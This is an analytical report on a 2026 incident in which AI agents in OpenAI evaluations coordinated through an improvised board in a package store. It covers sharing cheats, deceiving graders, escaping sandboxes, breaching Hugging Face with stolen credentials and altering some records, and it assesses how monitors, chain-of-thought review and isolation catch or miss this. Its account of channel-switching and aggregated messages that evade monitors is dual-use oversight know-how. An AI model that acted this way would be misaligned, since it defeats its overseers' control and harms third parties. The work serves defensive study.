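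Monitoring can reveal one fact about agents' messages and miss others. Someone who finds a folder full of notes knows where agents are writing, but may think the notes are clutter. Someone who reads an agent's request for a dataset may understand it without knowing that hundreds of other agents are looking for the same dataset.

### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how early the first signs came. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the main ones.

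| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI did not yet understand what this implied |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
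| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the store |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving the store's accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation within six hours, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 27 June, responders knew which board agents were writing to and roughly what it was for. They would not have learned much more from a better detector, but they lacked a reason to treat the board as serious. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so some suspicious traffic was to be expected, and that may have made it easier to let the evaluation continue.

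Eight days after responders identified the board, the leaders of the July response still didn't know its significance. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, closed the known route and let evaluations resume on 7 July.

Agents set off the last three warnings by scanning a network, overloading a service and making odd requests. None of the warnings came from reading messages. If the agents had quietly swapped answers and done nothing else, OpenAI might have had no alert.

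Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it acknowledges that this is easier to see in hindsight.

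### Finding and reading the messages

Monitoring one channel may miss messages that have moved to another. Before the store was rebuilt, agents wrote their notes in text files. Afterwards they wrote them in folder names, so to anyone searching only for new text files, the messaging would have appeared to stop. METR also found agents exchanging information in other parts of the store, on outside services and in Hugging Face datasets, although it believes these carried only a small share of the relevant traffic.

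Even the date when agents began writing to the store is uncertain. The main text of OpenAI's technical report starts with the 8 May file, but the table of events at the end lists one that agents wrote on 20 April. The table also records agents coordinating through a second copy of the package store by 17 June. Each date is only the earliest that investigators have confirmed.

Monitoring agents' messages isn't enough if agents also use what others leave behind by accident. Axios reports that on 19 July, agents running another internal model found security keys left over from earlier activity and used them to create a new administrator login. No one had sent the agents these keys in a message, so a monitor looking for conversation would have had no reason to flag the keys.

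Messages on the July board could be hard to interpret. One agent wrote `DB_DUMP_HF_token_now_conclusively401Invalid_via_browser__laneDead_noMutation`. 401 is the code a website returns when it rejects a login, so the agent was reporting that a Hugging Face login had stopped working and that this line of attack was over. "noMutation" presumably means that the agent changed nothing. Searching for alarming words would not have helped much, because agents called each other "poisoned" for having seen the answer to their own task, and a word as ordinary as "GO" could send an agent into another company's servers.

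People with far more context than a routine monitor also misread the board. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. About seven in eight entries contained no sentences, only pieces of files, which a monitor would have to collect and reassemble before it could tell a harmless script from a stolen dataset.

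The names on the board were only a rough guide to who had written what. Until early July, agents shared a login for the package store, so the login could not be used to tell them apart. On the rebuilt store, they could post without logging in. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. It became more confident once it had a fuller set of transcripts and could match almost any message to the action that posted it. A developer can do this because it has both the messages and the transcripts. Outsiders who see only the messages, like the researchers who studied DSEWiki, must rely on names and network addresses. Even the signatures that agents later adopted only tied a message to a key.

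The combined content of many messages is the hardest thing for a monitor to detect. If 100 agents take a 100-question test and each posts the answer to a different question, no post contains more than one answer, but anyone who reads them all has the complete answer key. A monitor that checks each post separately and treats a single answer as too trivial to report will never raise an alarm. OpenAI makes a similar point about security, that agents can combine weaknesses, logins and permissions into a route that isn't apparent to someone assessing each item alone.

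### What it took to read the July board

METR's investigation gives some idea of the work involved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

That is roughly $300 per transcript, so reading 50,000 runs at the same rate would cost about $15 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, because METR's analysts repeatedly reread the same material to answer different questions. But the figure helps explain why developers don't read everything closely.

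The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a third case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Like many agents on the board, the second analyst mistook approval from peers for permission.

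METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. METR did not notice any analyst lying to it, but could not rule this out. It still believes it could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI help.

The data also had gaps. METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, however, so METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample this small, even if all 100 messages had matched a transcript, up to about 3% of all messages could plausibly have come from agents outside the collection.

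How OpenAI chose the transcripts matters more. It first gave METR about 285 selected for signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196 that mentioned the board's location. The larger set gives a much better picture of the board's users, but it would not include an agent that communicated only through a channel nobody had thought to search for. Agents had also altered parts of some records, although METR found only small and obvious changes.

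### How many flags are right

Before anyone can investigate a board in this way, a monitor has to pick out a few suspicious runs from a very large number. Here is an invented example. A developer has 50,000 runs under way, and its monitor flags 90% of those that use an improvised board. It also wrongly flags 1% of the others. If u runs use the board,

share of flags that are right = 0.9u ÷ (0.9u + 0.01 × (50,000 − u))

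| Runs using the board | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 500 | 8% |
| 550 | 495 | about 495 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 1,080 | 488 | 69% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of board users changes. The July board had 53 agents posting after three hours and about 1,200 by the end. Flags from a monitor like this would therefore have been least reliable early on, when a warning could have done the most good.

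A monitor whose flags are right only 8% of the time can still be useful, because the agents share a board. Someone who checked the flags in random order would need to look at about 12 before finding a real board user. That run would reveal the board's location, and a simple text search for the location would find the others. OpenAI used this kind of search to collect the 1,196 transcripts for METR.

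A monitor can do better still if it records where each flagged run was writing. Suppose the 500 false flags are spread evenly across 500 folders, logs and websites, averaging one each. The chance that any of these places gets ten or more false flags is about 1 in 18,000. A board with 12 users would produce about 11 correct flags, all in the same place, so the developer could be fairly sure that something was going on there. Without the locations, it would take about 550 users before a single flag was as likely to be right as wrong.

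This assumes that the places are equally busy and that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. But in July, sandboxes had a legitimate reason to use the package store, so many false flags would have pointed there too. If 300 of the 500 did, chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 17, and another 45 would look odd but not be conclusive. A single broken tool might also cause a hundred false flags in one place. The monitor should therefore record the folder as well as the service. A sudden cluster of entries beginning with "zz" would have been far more distinctive than heavy use of a package store.

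OpenAI's newer system also accepts false alarms in its early stages and removes them in later ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the version the company published on 29 October 2026. Its first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks at the context, such as the purpose of an evaluation, and reconstructs what happened.

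In the example with 50 board users, suppose a second reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones. About 41 correct and 25 false flags remain, so 62% are correct and people have about 66 cases to check instead of 545. But the two reviewers together catch 81% of board users, while the first reviewer alone catches 90%. The improvement would be smaller if the second reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the first, which is quite possible when both are language models.

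OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag for further review. If the probes had missed five board users, this sample would include at least one of them about 23% of the time. The sample is better for measuring how much the probes miss than for finding any particular agent. Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the AI reviewer.

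### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought can contain information that its messages leave out. One agent that found the July board wrote, in a passage METR quotes, "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents." (Artifactory is the software behind the package store.) A monitor reading that sentence would have learned where agents were writing and what they were using the place for, without decoding any folder names.

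OpenAI says the agents were also "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated grader, and it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. METR isn't sure why the agents worried about a grader reading their actions but not about it reading their reasoning. It says one possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If so, a developer that began rewarding innocent-looking reasoning might lose some of its best evidence.

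OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought before July, but its technical report says these efforts focused mostly on internal coding, not on the research workloads where the board appeared. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review internal coding agents' completed sessions and sent suspicious cases to people. Waiting for sessions to end would also have delayed review of the July agents, many of which ran for days.

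In August, OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it had since added would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

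This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test on its own system, after the fact, and METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also says that it used the lessons of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this sort of behaviour in past runs. If the system in the replay had the same improvements, the result is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar incident. A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, found the board and let the evaluation continue.

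The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at about 04:40 on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, an alert 30 hours earlier would have come late in the evening of 9 July, nearly a day after the July board began. It could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the alert would have been about a sandbox escape, and by then agents had been sharing a way to cheat on every task for most of a day. The replay is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would notice agents that only exchange messages.

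A live case from September is more convincing evidence of how quickly monitoring can work, because the monitor could not have been tuned to the incident in advance. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. However, this is only one success, and it again concerned internet access.

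OpenAI gives the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as one reason for spending more on chain-of-thought monitoring. But the digit-sum experiment, in which Astra agents unknowingly shared a store, shows what such monitoring can miss. The agents used each other's entries without mentioning any other party in their reasoning, apparently because they thought the store was their own. A monitor that searched their reasoning for mentions of other agents would have found none. To detect the sharing, it would also have needed a record of which run wrote each entry and which run read it.

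OpenAI has also tested a system that reviews actions that need special permission before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Such a system could stop an agent from using what it learned on a board, but posting a note may not need special permission, and then the system would not review it.

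### What OpenAI's rules now require

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. The most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

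The rule about pausing would probably have changed what happened on 27 June, when responders had a true alert but no rule requiring them to stop. Under the new rule, uncertainty about whether the board mattered would have counted in favour of a pause. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Someone who finds a board would then not have to argue from scratch that it is important.

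These rules still leave agents some time to communicate. By late October, OpenAI was moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. If a check comes 30 minutes after the first message, the notification takes another 30 minutes, and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, agents have had an hour and a half to post. At the rate they posted in the first three hours of the July board, they would send about 600 messages in that time. The suggestion about how ExploitGym generated its answers appeared on that board within the first hour.

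The rules also depend on having few enough alerts for people to take each one seriously. In the example with 50 board users, checking 545 flags at half an hour each would take more than 270 hours. Pausing for every unresolved flag would soon stop research, and staff might start dismissing alerts too readily to avoid that. With the second reviewer, checking takes about 33 hours, which a large team could manage.

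### The argument for an approved venue

Developers might find it easier to monitor messages if they gave agents an approved place to leave them. This argument assumes that agents with a reason to share will look for somewhere to do it, that they will choose an approved place if they have one, and that developers can read messages more easily there than in an improvised one. If so, forbidding all communication would mostly hide it from developers.

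There is good evidence that some agents look for a place to exchange messages. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July, less than three days after OpenAI replaced the store that held their first board, and agents in AISI's tests left notes on GitHub. But only a small minority of OpenAI's agents used the July board, and no model had ever solved most of the tasks discussed there. Developers could therefore also reduce the demand for channels by repairing broken tasks. They are unlikely to eliminate that demand, and with enough runs, a few determined agents can start a channel for the rest.

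Whether agents would choose the approved venue is much less certain. The July board doesn't test this, because its agents had no approved way to reach agents working on other tasks. OpenAI's collaboration tool connects agents that work on the same task. Agents do seem to prefer what is convenient. For example, agents that could already reach the internet through the package store switched to an outside server because it was more flexible. A well-designed board with search and inboxes would be much more convenient than a list of folder names.

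However, an agent that wants to cheat has a reason to avoid a channel it expects to be monitored. Many agents on the July board expected a grader to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. If they had expected the same grader to read an approved board, they might have discussed their honest attempts there and their cheats on another channel. The developer would then see many reassuring messages on the approved board but none of the messages about cheating, which it most needed to see.

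A developer could measure this with a fairly simple experiment that gives agents an approved board and a shared folder meant for temporary files, and tells half of them that monitors read the board. If the warned agents posted more in the folder than the others did, the board would be losing some of the messages it was meant to attract. Some tasks should include a tempting shortcut, since agents with nothing to hide would have little reason to avoid the board. OpenAI is training agents to better resist manipulation through unverified channels, which might make approved ones more attractive.

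An approved venue would be easier to monitor in some respects. Monitors would know where it was, and accounts could show which run wrote each post. Required fields, like those on the forums for AI researchers, would make posts easier to understand. The developer could also hold each post until a monitor had checked it, so that other agents never saw the harmful ones. On an improvised board, other agents may read a message before a monitor finds it.

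But approval would also remove a useful warning sign. On the July board, any post by an agent showed that something had gone wrong. If all 50,000 runs may post, a post alone is no longer evidence of a problem, so the monitor has to judge the content of every message, and there would probably be many more of them. It would also be no easier to see what the messages contain when combined, since 100 agents can assemble an answer key on an approved forum just as they can in a package store.

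### The case for isolation

For many evaluations, the developer can't allow sharing, however well it can read the messages, because an evaluation normally measures what one agent can do. In the earlier example of a thousand agents looking for one method, about 1% succeed on their own, but nearly all probably would with a shared board. A developer that didn't know about the board would think the model almost certain to solve a task that it usually fails alone.

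Sharing also makes a result less certain than it looks. Developers repeat an evaluation so that lucky and unlucky attempts average out, which works best when the attempts are independent. If the results of n attempts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. The developer would have paid for a thousand attempts and learned about as much as from ten, and reading every message afterwards would not restore the lost information. It might at least tell the developer to discard the result.

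Isolation also makes a false belief or a bad plan more likely to stay in the run where it began, and no peer can send an agent "GO". In training, an isolated agent can't earn a reward with an answer that another agent found, so the reward reinforces solving the task rather than copying answers.

Isolation is hard to achieve. OpenAI intended the July agents to be isolated, but one shared service connected them. It has since removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and put two separate layers of network controls around its riskiest runs, so that one failure need not open a path. Developers could go further by giving every run its own copy of the software it needs, or a store that agents can read but not change. Private stores stopped the exchange in the digit-sum experiment, but real sandboxes contain many more services, and each new one may connect agents again.

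The better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn. If it wants to know what one agent can do, it should isolate the runs and treat any message between them as a fault. If it wants a group to solve a research problem, an approved venue makes sense, since sharing can improve the group's result and the developer isn't scoring agents individually. In training, the developer could allow sharing on team tasks and prevent it on the others. OpenAI did roughly that, but believes the habit of sharing spread from the team tasks to the others.

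Isolated agents may still need to tell someone that a task is broken. The agent that wrote the note of 12 May needed a missing file, and the people who had set the task were better placed to help than other agents were. With a channel that agents could write to but only the developers could read, it could have reported the missing file without leaving anything for other agents to find.
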